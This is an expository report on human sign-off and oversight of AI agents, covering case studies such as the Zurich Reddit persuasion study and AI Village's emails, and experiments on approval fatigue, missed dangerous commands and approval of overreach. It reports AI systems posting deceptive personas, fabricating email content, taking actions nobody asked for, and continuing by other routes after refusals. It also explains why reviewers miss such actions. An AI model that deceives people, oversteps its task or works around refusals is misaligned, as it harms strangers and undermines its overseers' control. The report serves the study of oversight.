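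Approval prompts would probably have done less to prevent bad prices. In two of the four markets, Anthropic secretly assigned some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Across the items that sold in both markets under different models, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in an experiment where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was the fair midpoint.

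Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other. When asked to rank the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. A seller who sees only a finished deal for a bike at $38 can't know that another agent would have got $65, so there is little reason to expect them to refuse it. These people were surveyed after the event, though, and someone asked to approve a sale beforehand might look harder at the price.

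### Reddit comments that passed review

A University of Zurich team had a person check each message in a study of whether AI-written arguments change people's minds. The study took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their view award the commenter who persuaded them a mark called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers commented on 1,061 posts without disclosing that AI had written the comments.

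According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software selected suitable posts and randomly assigned each to one of three styles of reply. For one style, a separate language model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Language models then wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. A "semi-automated" account posted the chosen reply, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

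A researcher reviewed every comment "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". The summary doesn't report how many comments the reviewers rejected, if any. The reviewers also had little to choose from if, as one would expect, the 15 losing candidates were eliminated before the review.

The reviewers approved comments that included invented life stories. The forum's moderators found accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). One comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, asked how a team that meant to post nothing unethical could explain a comment whose author claimed to be a centrist with a Hispanic wife.

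Fatigue is unlikely to explain why the reviewers approved these comments. The workload was about nine comments a day, and even a quick reading would show that a language model was falsely claiming to be a rape survivor. The reviewers probably applied a test that such comments could pass. In the statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers say they checked that the comments "were not harmful". A polite, well-argued comment from a fictitious survivor may look harmless to a reviewer who asks only whether the text will hurt its reader. That test doesn't cover whether the comment is true or whether the reader agreed to hear it from a machine.

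A reviewer who asked the second question would have had to refuse all the comments, because the forum bans undisclosed AI-generated text. The researchers admitted breaking this rule, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. They had settled the most contested point when they designed the experiment, before anybody reviewed a comment.

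An ethics committee at the university had approved the study in advance. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised ones, without consulting it again. If so, nobody reviewed the new method, although a reviewer still checked the individual comments.

The AI comments seemed to work, earning deltas at three to six times the human rate. The researchers say no forum user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written them. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but maintained that the study yielded important insights at minimal risk. It later said that the researchers would not publish the results, as Live Science reported, and that its committee would review such studies more strictly.

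### Thank-you emails that nobody reviewed

In AI Village, no one checked the agents' messages. Sage, a non-profit, launched the project in April 2025 and runs it through the site AI Digest. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a Google account with a working mailbox.

On 22 December 2025 the organisers told ten agents to "do random acts of kindness" for a variety of people. An act counted only if the agents received confirmation that it was appreciated. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators. This was hardly overreach, because thanking strangers by email was a fairly natural reading of the instructions.

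One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the project's public records. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, got Pike's address from a software change he had contributed to a public code archive. It typed the address, the subject and the text in separate sessions, then sent the email about six minutes after reporting that it had found the address. Afterwards it confirmed that the email had gone out by checking that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, but it had no procedure for finding out whether the recipient might want the email.

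Pike responded with a furious public post. Dan Abramov, a software developer, and Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, also complained. According to the project's account of the week, van Rossum's full reply was "Stop." A Claude model wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

AI Digest's November post *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an earlier case in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails never reached anyone.

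Willison thinks the organisers drew the wrong lesson from those emails. He argues that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the organisers were wrong to let them send unsolicited messages to real people "without any human review". He thinks a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also objects to the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic for an experiment it hadn't run.

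Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really dealt with the problem. The project aims to find out how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, which they can't do without contacting the outside world. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anybody's time. He conceded that the team should probably have acted sooner, and said it had now instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

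Willison first thought disabling the agents' email accounts would be better, then realised that an agent with an unrestricted browser could register for a free one elsewhere. Having a person review every message would take a lot of work. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the project has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours, which is 27 times as many agent hours to supervise.

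A reviewer also probably would not have stopped the email to Pike. It was courteous, described his career in detail and included a notice that an AI system had written it. Binksmith said the reaction was more negative than the team would have predicted. An organiser who expected people to be pleased, or at worst indifferent, might well have approved the email. A reviewer would have been more likely to stop the campaign as a whole, because anyone asked to approve a fiftieth thank-you note would probably question whether the earlier ones had achieved anything.

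Willison repeated his demand in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (May 2026). He objected that Mona had taken up the time of suppliers and the Swedish police. The police had to send back its application for outdoor seating because it included a sketch of a street the agent had never seen. He wrote that such experiments should keep their own operators "in-the-loop for outbound actions that affect other people". An operator in Stockholm could have caught the error by comparing the sketch with the street. Sign-off is most useful in cases like this, where the error is plain to anyone on the spot and an official would otherwise have to deal with it.

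### Approval is not the recipient's consent

An experimenter who approves an agent's email accepts responsibility for sending it, but the recipient still hasn't agreed to anything. Project Deal and the Zurich study show that an experiment can have approval or consent without the other. In Project Deal, everyone who traded had volunteered to let an agent trade for them, but nobody approved the individual trades. In the Zurich study, a researcher approved every comment, but none of the readers knew there was an experiment.

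Much ordinary contact needs no special consent. A caterer who advertises a menu has invited orders, so an agent can order sandwiches and pay for them as any customer would. Consent becomes a problem when an experiment goes beyond what people invited or agreed to. The TaskRabbit worker accepted a paid job and received the money and a tip, but had not agreed to take part in a test of whether GPT-4 could acquire resources. The worker even asked whether the client was a robot, and a truthful answer would have revealed the test. People on r/ChangeMyView had invited strangers to argue with them, under rules that led them to expect humans.

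The email to Pike included a notice that an AI system had written it and that conversations with the system are published by default. Pike could decide whether to answer on those terms, but he was already involved in the experiment by the time he read the notice.

The Zurich researchers had a serious argument against asking forum users for consent first. Most earlier studies of AI persuasion used paid participants who knew that researchers were observing them, and people may respond differently when they know. The Zurich study would have had the same problem if everyone on the forum had agreed in advance to argue with a machine. The moderators countered that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without unwitting participants. But users can't award deltas to new arguments in a downloaded copy, so it doesn't fully replace the live forum.

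Even if deception is sometimes justified, the person checking messages is badly placed to decide when, because the decision depends on the whole plan, including how many people the study affects and what they will learn afterwards. An ethics committee should decide whether a study may go ahead without consent, together with the community's representatives if it has any. The moderators said they would have declined the Zurich study if the team had asked. A moderator also told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and the university's ethics committee has since promised to coordinate with communities before such studies.

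Other experiments avoided the problem by limiting who the agents dealt with. Vend's wholesalers in the first phase were members of the experimental team, and its customers were Anthropic employees who knew they were dealing with an AI. After the complaints, AI Village told its agents to email only people who had contacted them first. The agents then built a form for people to request help and asked Binksmith to approve it, but he had not answered by the end of the day.

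A group organising a talk could do something similar. The organiser would personally write to the speaker to ask whether an AI agent may handle the arrangements. If the speaker agrees, whoever reviews the agent's later emails only has to judge whether each one is good.

### How the arrangements compare

| Experiment | Who decided on outbound actions | What that person saw | Did the agent know? | What the person could refuse |
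|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and TaskRabbit | The researcher operating the browser | Every command, plus the agent's written reasoning | Nothing in the published part of the prompt told it | Any click or message |
| Project Vend, first phase | Andon Labs staff for orders; nobody for messages to customers | The agent's emails | It knew about the helpers but not that they played the wholesalers | Orders and physical work |
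| Project Vend, second phase | A person for purchases | Not reported | It had to ask, having no means of payment | Purchases, but not promises made on Slack |
| Stockholm café | The agent | Baristas saw the goods on delivery | It knew that it had human staff | Physical work, but not the order behind it |
| Project Deal | The agents | Participants saw the finished deals | There was no reviewer | No right of refusal reported |
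| Zurich study | A researcher | The comment before posting | Not reported | Any single comment |
| AI Village, December 2025 | The agents | Organisers could follow the agents' activity | There was no reviewer | Nothing in advance; later, unsolicited email as a category, by instruction |

In the GPT-4 test and the Zurich study, a person saw each message before it went out and could have stopped it. In both cases, a reviewer knowingly let through false messages that deceived a stranger. The GPT-4 researcher wanted to see what the model would do next, and the Zurich reviewers belonged to a team whose study required undisclosed AI comments. A reviewer from outside the research team, with no stake in the results, would have found it easier to block those messages.

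## How attention falls as approvals accumulate

The reviewers in the Zurich study read the comments they approved. Other reviewers want to stop bad actions but gradually stop looking for them. Two psychological effects contribute to this approval fatigue. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring, such as a prompt that has appeared forty times without consequence. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare, even while looking for it. An organiser who has to approve every click risks habituation. If her agent rarely makes mistakes, the prevalence effect may also lead her to miss one, even if she gets only a few prompts a day.

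### Habituation to repeated prompts

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people 50 cents to answer as many pop-up dialogs as they could in five minutes. Each dialog had a status line that counted their answers, and only the "yes" button worked. About halfway through, the researchers switched on the "no" button and replaced the count with an instruction to press it to finish the study early. Only 14% of the people with an ordinary dialog pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared, even though they would have kept their full pay.

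Another group saw 22 dialogs before the change, far fewer than the first group, and 13% of its members responded immediately. Their attention had probably fallen about as far as it would.

Everyone in that experiment had seen many dialogs before the instruction appeared, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the repetition had reduced attention. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment and added groups with little habituation. Increasing the habituation cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third.

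The task was artificial, since participants only had to click "yes" quickly and nothing bad could come of it. An organiser approving a catering order has more reason to read the prompt, but she also sees many other notifications on the same screen, which may affect how she treats it. *The Fog of Warnings* describes an online experiment in which people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to heed it. The researchers rule out fatigue and attribute the effect to generalisation from one kind of message to another. If they are right, a rest won't necessarily restore the organiser's attention, and she may read even the first approval prompt of a study less carefully because of the notifications she has dismissed that morning.

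Habituation also develops over periods longer than five minutes. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) describes research that included brain and eye-tracking measurements and a week-long experiment. People paid less attention to the warnings the more often they saw them.

### Missing errors because they are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among other objects in pictures resembling x-rays of baggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures contained one, they missed 30%.

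The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a setting where half the cases had cancer. According to a summary of the study, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the later reading.

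Reviewers also seem more likely to miss rarer kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An organiser who has corrected several wrong quantities may therefore keep checking quantities and overlook the first email that offers a speaker a fee.

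One explanation is that people's minds wander when there is little to find. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

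A reviewer therefore tends to miss a larger share of bad actions when the agent proposes fewer of them. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the reviewer performs like the people in the baggage experiment. If half the actions are bad, she misses 7% of them and 35 get through. If only 1% are bad, she misses 30% of them and three get through. The better agent is still much safer, but fewer than one bad action would have got through if she had still missed only 7%. The exact rates won't carry over to sign-off, because finding a tool in a cluttered picture is a different task from noticing a wrong date in an email.

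### Anthropic's test with a planted command

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's programming agent, edits files and runs commands. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before many of these actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

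Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts.

The refusal rate fell steeply, but its low starting point matters more. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early, before many prompts had accumulated, approved it. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, about 36 of the 910 approvals would have been refusals, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of them.

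The testers may already have had a habit of approving after years of dismissing other dialogs. In another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people reviewing online games saw a single request to install software. With an ordinary dialog, 63% installed it when the publisher was Microsoft and 61% when it was "Miicr0s0ft". The suspicious name made almost no difference, even though nobody had seen a series of prompts during the experiment.

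### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic also reports that ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are inattentive. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and 30 of the actions are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one bad action on average. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which actions were bad, which the planted command made possible.

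The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that newer models propose fewer things worth refusing. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it counted the prompts the same way both times.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan describes the work as a whole and a user can compare it with what she wanted. But she might also reject a harmless plan because she prefers another approach, so the difference reflects more than attention.

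The approval rate also leaves out actions that users have exempted from prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A user who approves 97% of the prompts she sees may be signing off on a much smaller share of what her agent does.

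Users' accounts suggest why they create such rules. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests.

Of the 107 survey participants who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The 47.7% isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, who were a different group. Still, the large difference suggests that people overestimate how carefully they read, or that careful reading often isn't enough.

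The survey also suggests that attention is selective. More than three quarters of participants said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these self-reports are accurate, a reviewer who approves ordinary prompts in a second might still slow down for an unusual payment, provided she notices that it is unusual.

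### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic's testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed that whoever ran the study had made it safe. Such conditions can make people much less cautious. In an earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues, which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues summarise, participants did a banking task while increasingly alarming clues suggested that it was unsafe to continue. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every clue, compared with one third of those using their own passwords.

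On that evidence, people with something at stake might catch about twice as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, but they would still approve nearly three quarters of them. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them and may have been more careful than usual, which would bias the results in the other direction.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, so people evidently let such actions through in their own projects too. But flagged sessions are not typical, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful actions users refused, so the figure doesn't show what share they caught.

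Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Approval prompts show a command but not its effects. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

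Anthropic calls its planted commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't publish any of them, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. Even if some testers didn't understand the commands, that alone can't explain the fall over a session, because they are unlikely to understand commands less well after 50 prompts than at the start.

The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who approve everything immediately get through more prompts than those who read them, so the group with 50 or more may contain more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor timed the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers the 17% and 5% are based on.

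Testers who saw the command late had already watched the agent propose dozens of acceptable actions, so they may have approved it more from growing trust in the agent than from tiredness. Both lead people to miss the command, but they call for different remedies. The experiments on pop-up dialogs give better evidence that repetition itself reduces attention, because the researchers varied how much repetition people experienced.

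Anthropic had an interest in the result because it benefits if customers let its agents work for hours without interruption. It published the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August. The count of 143 refusals may still be accurate, but an independent test with published commands and random timing would be more convincing.

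In its earlier post, Anthropic wrote that the automated check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An update dated October 2026 extended the new default to most of the company's apps, although the published data cover only Claude Code. A research group that uses one of those apps should check that the app still asks for approval before sending or buying anything.

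### What carries over to emails and purchases

A researcher who approves emails and purchases has several advantages over Anthropic's testers. She can read an email in full, whereas a command's effects may be hidden in a script. She is spending her own group's money, and the messages go out under its name. She probably also gets fewer prompts. The forty outbound actions of a month-long event come to one or two a day, while Anthropic says that programmers face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts daily. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a plain error such as 300 sandwiches, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

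The number of prompts can grow quickly if an agent is free to contact strangers. The AI Village agents that tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks would have given a reviewer more than twenty prompts a day. The people in the pop-up experiment had largely stopped noticing changes after 22 dialogs, but they answered the dialogs within a few minutes without a break. Neither that number nor Anthropic's 50 is a safe limit for someone who answers a few prompts each morning.

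The prevalence effect may well carry over better than the testers' catch rate, because the radiologists were experts doing their normal work and still missed more cancers when cancer was rare. An organiser whose agent has sent sixty good emails is in a similar position when the sixty-first contains the wrong date. Having few prompts to review won't protect her if she should approve nearly all of them.

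The experimenter who approves the agent's actions may start out more alert than a radiologist, because she is running the experiment partly to see what the agent gets wrong. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, and expecting frequent errors might have a similar effect. That advantage will probably fade if the agent makes no visible mistake for three weeks.

The participants in these studies included online workers, radiologists, programmers and paid testers, but no experimenters approving their own agent's emails and purchases. A research group therefore can't take its expected catch rate from these studies, and 5% or 17% would be as much of a guess as the 75% in the sandwich example.

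The dangerous commands were also meant to be recognisable from the prompt alone. Many bad actions in a live experiment, like the photographer's booking, would look acceptable. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and most of the overreach went ahead because they explicitly approved it.

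## Why people approve actions nobody asked for

An organiser can read the first approval prompt of an experiment carefully, understand it and still approve something she never requested, such as a photographer for an evening talk. She may consider whether photographs would be useful without considering whether they were part of the job.

### A simulated day with seven extra actions

The experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite tested this kind of approval directly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day. The assistant handled an inbox and a calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and the remaining travel plans in the evening.

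The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and replying to a dinner invitation, were necessary for the day's stated goals, and the other seven were overreach. Every participant saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, which gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

- **Approval of every action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
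- **Automated review.** 44 people used a version in which a language model had already let eight of the necessary actions through. They decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

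People who were asked to allow or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. They were clearly judging what they saw, since someone who always pressed "allow" would have blocked nothing. They took about eight seconds per decision, and on average they still allowed nearly three of the seven extra actions.

The table shows how many people approved each extra action when a prompt asked them about it.

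| Extra action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |
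| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |

People approved the airport call most often. It costs nothing, sounds considerate and has no obvious way to go wrong. Without it, the group that had to approve every action would have blocked about 68% of the overreach. People approved the public post least often, perhaps because it tells strangers that nobody is at home. Approval rates for the other five actions were almost identical, although the actions ranged from a $12 purchase to a permanent deletion. With only 34 people in the group, differences of one or two approvals aren't meaningful.

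Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the day's goals, whether or not the participant liked the idea, and told participants there were no right or wrong answers. A traveller who knowingly accepts a lounge pass has added to her request. This reasoning is weaker when the action affects somebody else, such as the person who answers the phone at the airport, who hasn't agreed to anything.

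Other approvals went against what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about what an assistant should do by itself. One question described an assistant that buys an optional add-on or pass "you didn't ask for". In the group with standing rules, participants who had answered "never" to such a question later got a prompt for the matching action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24.

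Yan can't tell whether these people had reconsidered their earlier objection or overlooked it. The wording may have contributed, since the earlier question said that nobody had requested the purchase, while the prompt said only "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". To recognise the overreach, participants had to remember the day's goals and compare the action with them. That comparison is harder in a real experiment if the person on duty on Thursday didn't write the instructions the agent received on Monday.

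Refusing an action may not be enough to limit the agent either. A developer who had refused several requests told Salerno and colleagues that the agent then carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit the refusals were meant to set.

### Why people with standing rules blocked less

The group with standing rules blocked only 97 of 245 cases of overreach (39.6%), 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action. This happened even though writing rules before any tempting offer appears might seem to protect people better.

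The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask me first". Yan points out that this option postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise. These rules sent 199 cases of overreach to the participants as prompts, and the participants approved 133. Another 15 cases ran automatically under "do it automatically" rules. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 cases without a prompt.

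People who set standing rules also approved a larger share of the overreach they were asked about, 67% compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action. Part of the gap arises because anyone who had chosen "never" for an action wasn't asked about it. But that can't explain all of it, because counting all seven actions for every participant, including actions the rules settled, 60% of the overreach went ahead under standing rules and 40% when people were asked to approve every action.

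It is unclear why people who had written the rules resisted the same prompts less. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or assumed that any action the rules let through was acceptable. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling did not indicate how much they blocked.

The participants' reluctance to choose "never" is easier to understand. A ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, and the "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. But only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, where both actions were overreach and the rule would have blocked nothing necessary. Participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

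The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. Once Yan included the time people spent setting up the rules, the saving was about 13 seconds over the whole session, which could be due to chance.

A standing rule also needs software to identify which actions the rule covers. In the simulated day, Yan assigned the categories by hand. For real use, Yan built a separate program that sits between an agent and its tools. It uses a language model to label what each tool can do, based on the tool's name, description and accepted inputs. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's full set of labels matched the human annotators' 69% of the time, and its label for the main kind of action matched 90% of the time. The test set was chosen to include many ambiguous tools.

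Such errors matter most for a "never" rule. In a simulation, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and it stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the missed share to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five also received different action labels between runs.

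Another weakness for an experiment with outbound actions is that the program classifies the tool regardless of how the agent uses it. An email tool gets the same label whether the agent is writing to the invited speaker or to a newspaper. Yan considers the program too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself.

### How far to trust the 113-person study

Yan recruited US residents through the company UserTesting on 4 and 5 August 2026 and paid them $10 for about 11 minutes. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone because it was much smaller than the others. Those later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and may have differed from the earlier ones.

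They don't seem to have caused the result. In the original random sample, the group with standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, although only 16 people had standing rules. The evidence that automated review beat standing rules is weaker. The automated review group blocked 53.9% of overreach, but its lead was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

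The study had no ethics review because Yan funded it independently and had no access to a review board. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation touched no real accounts, so the risk to them was small. No institution checked the protocol, though this doesn't make the numbers less accurate. Yan registered the main outcomes and the rules for excluding participants before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The analysis of why people with rules approved more was exploratory.

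The main weakness for this report is that nothing was at stake. It is easy to accept a lounge pass when an imaginary traveller pays for it. An organiser spending her group's money might refuse more often, though she might also care more about the convenience.

### Prompts that show a command instead of its effect

Yan's participants knew what they were approving, but many users of real products have less information. According to Wang and colleagues, some products by default show only the question "Allow this action?" Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Products mostly use more informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, for file edits.

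Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of their 290 misuse reports partly to uninformative prompts. They reproduce one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a user had asked to replace a word in a file. Codex displayed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. A reader who doesn't know the notation can't tell that the script will change only one word. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that editing command.

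Short, familiar commands can also hide their effects, as the setup script did. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary command to build a program runs hidden code written by someone else, which reads the user's secret login key. Reading the approval prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because the prompt doesn't show what the hidden code does.

The 31 reports are 11% of the total, but this isn't the share of all prompts that are uninformative, because Zhong and colleagues collected only reports of misuse and security flaws, most of them from a public site where programmers report faults. Nobody knows how many equally obscure prompts led to no harm. Users who never understood what they had approved may also have blamed the harm on something else.

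The same can happen with emails and purchases. A prompt may show the full text of an invitation and an ordinary-looking address such as "friends@", but not that the address forwards to 900 people. If the agent orders sandwiches through a caterer's website, the total might be correct even though a ticked box further up the page starts a weekly delivery.

### Trust in a system that usually works

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* defines automation complacency as a decline in how well people monitor a system once it does the work for them. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training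 doesn't remove it.

Complacency, unlike approval fatigue, doesn't require a long series of prompts. An organiser may get only two prompts on a busy day and approve both between phone calls because the agent has done well so far. A reviewer with nothing else to do is less likely to become complacent.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias, a tendency to follow a system's wrong advice, from complacency, which they associate with cases where the system fails to give advice. Both can affect sign-off. The organiser shows automation bias if she believes an agent's summary that wrongly describes the photographer as part of the agreed plan. She shows complacency if she misses a calendar clash because the agent, which usually warns her about clashes, gave no warning.

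*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at the same technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An organiser who approves a payment because it matches a plan she read days earlier is relying on the plan in much the same way.

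A quick approval isn't proof of trust. Salerno and colleagues note that people may keep approving requests out of habit or because they have a deadline, even if they doubt the agent.

### Confident reviewers who missed the error

People can also check an agent's work, find no errors and become confident for the wrong reason. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that failed an automatic check in two, and was wrong but still passed the check in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

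Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Before accepting the code, participants in 65 of the 71 cases did more than run the required check, but what they did often couldn't have revealed the defect. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or telling the agent to check its own work.

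One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the standard example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed it. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those cases they didn't realise what it meant.

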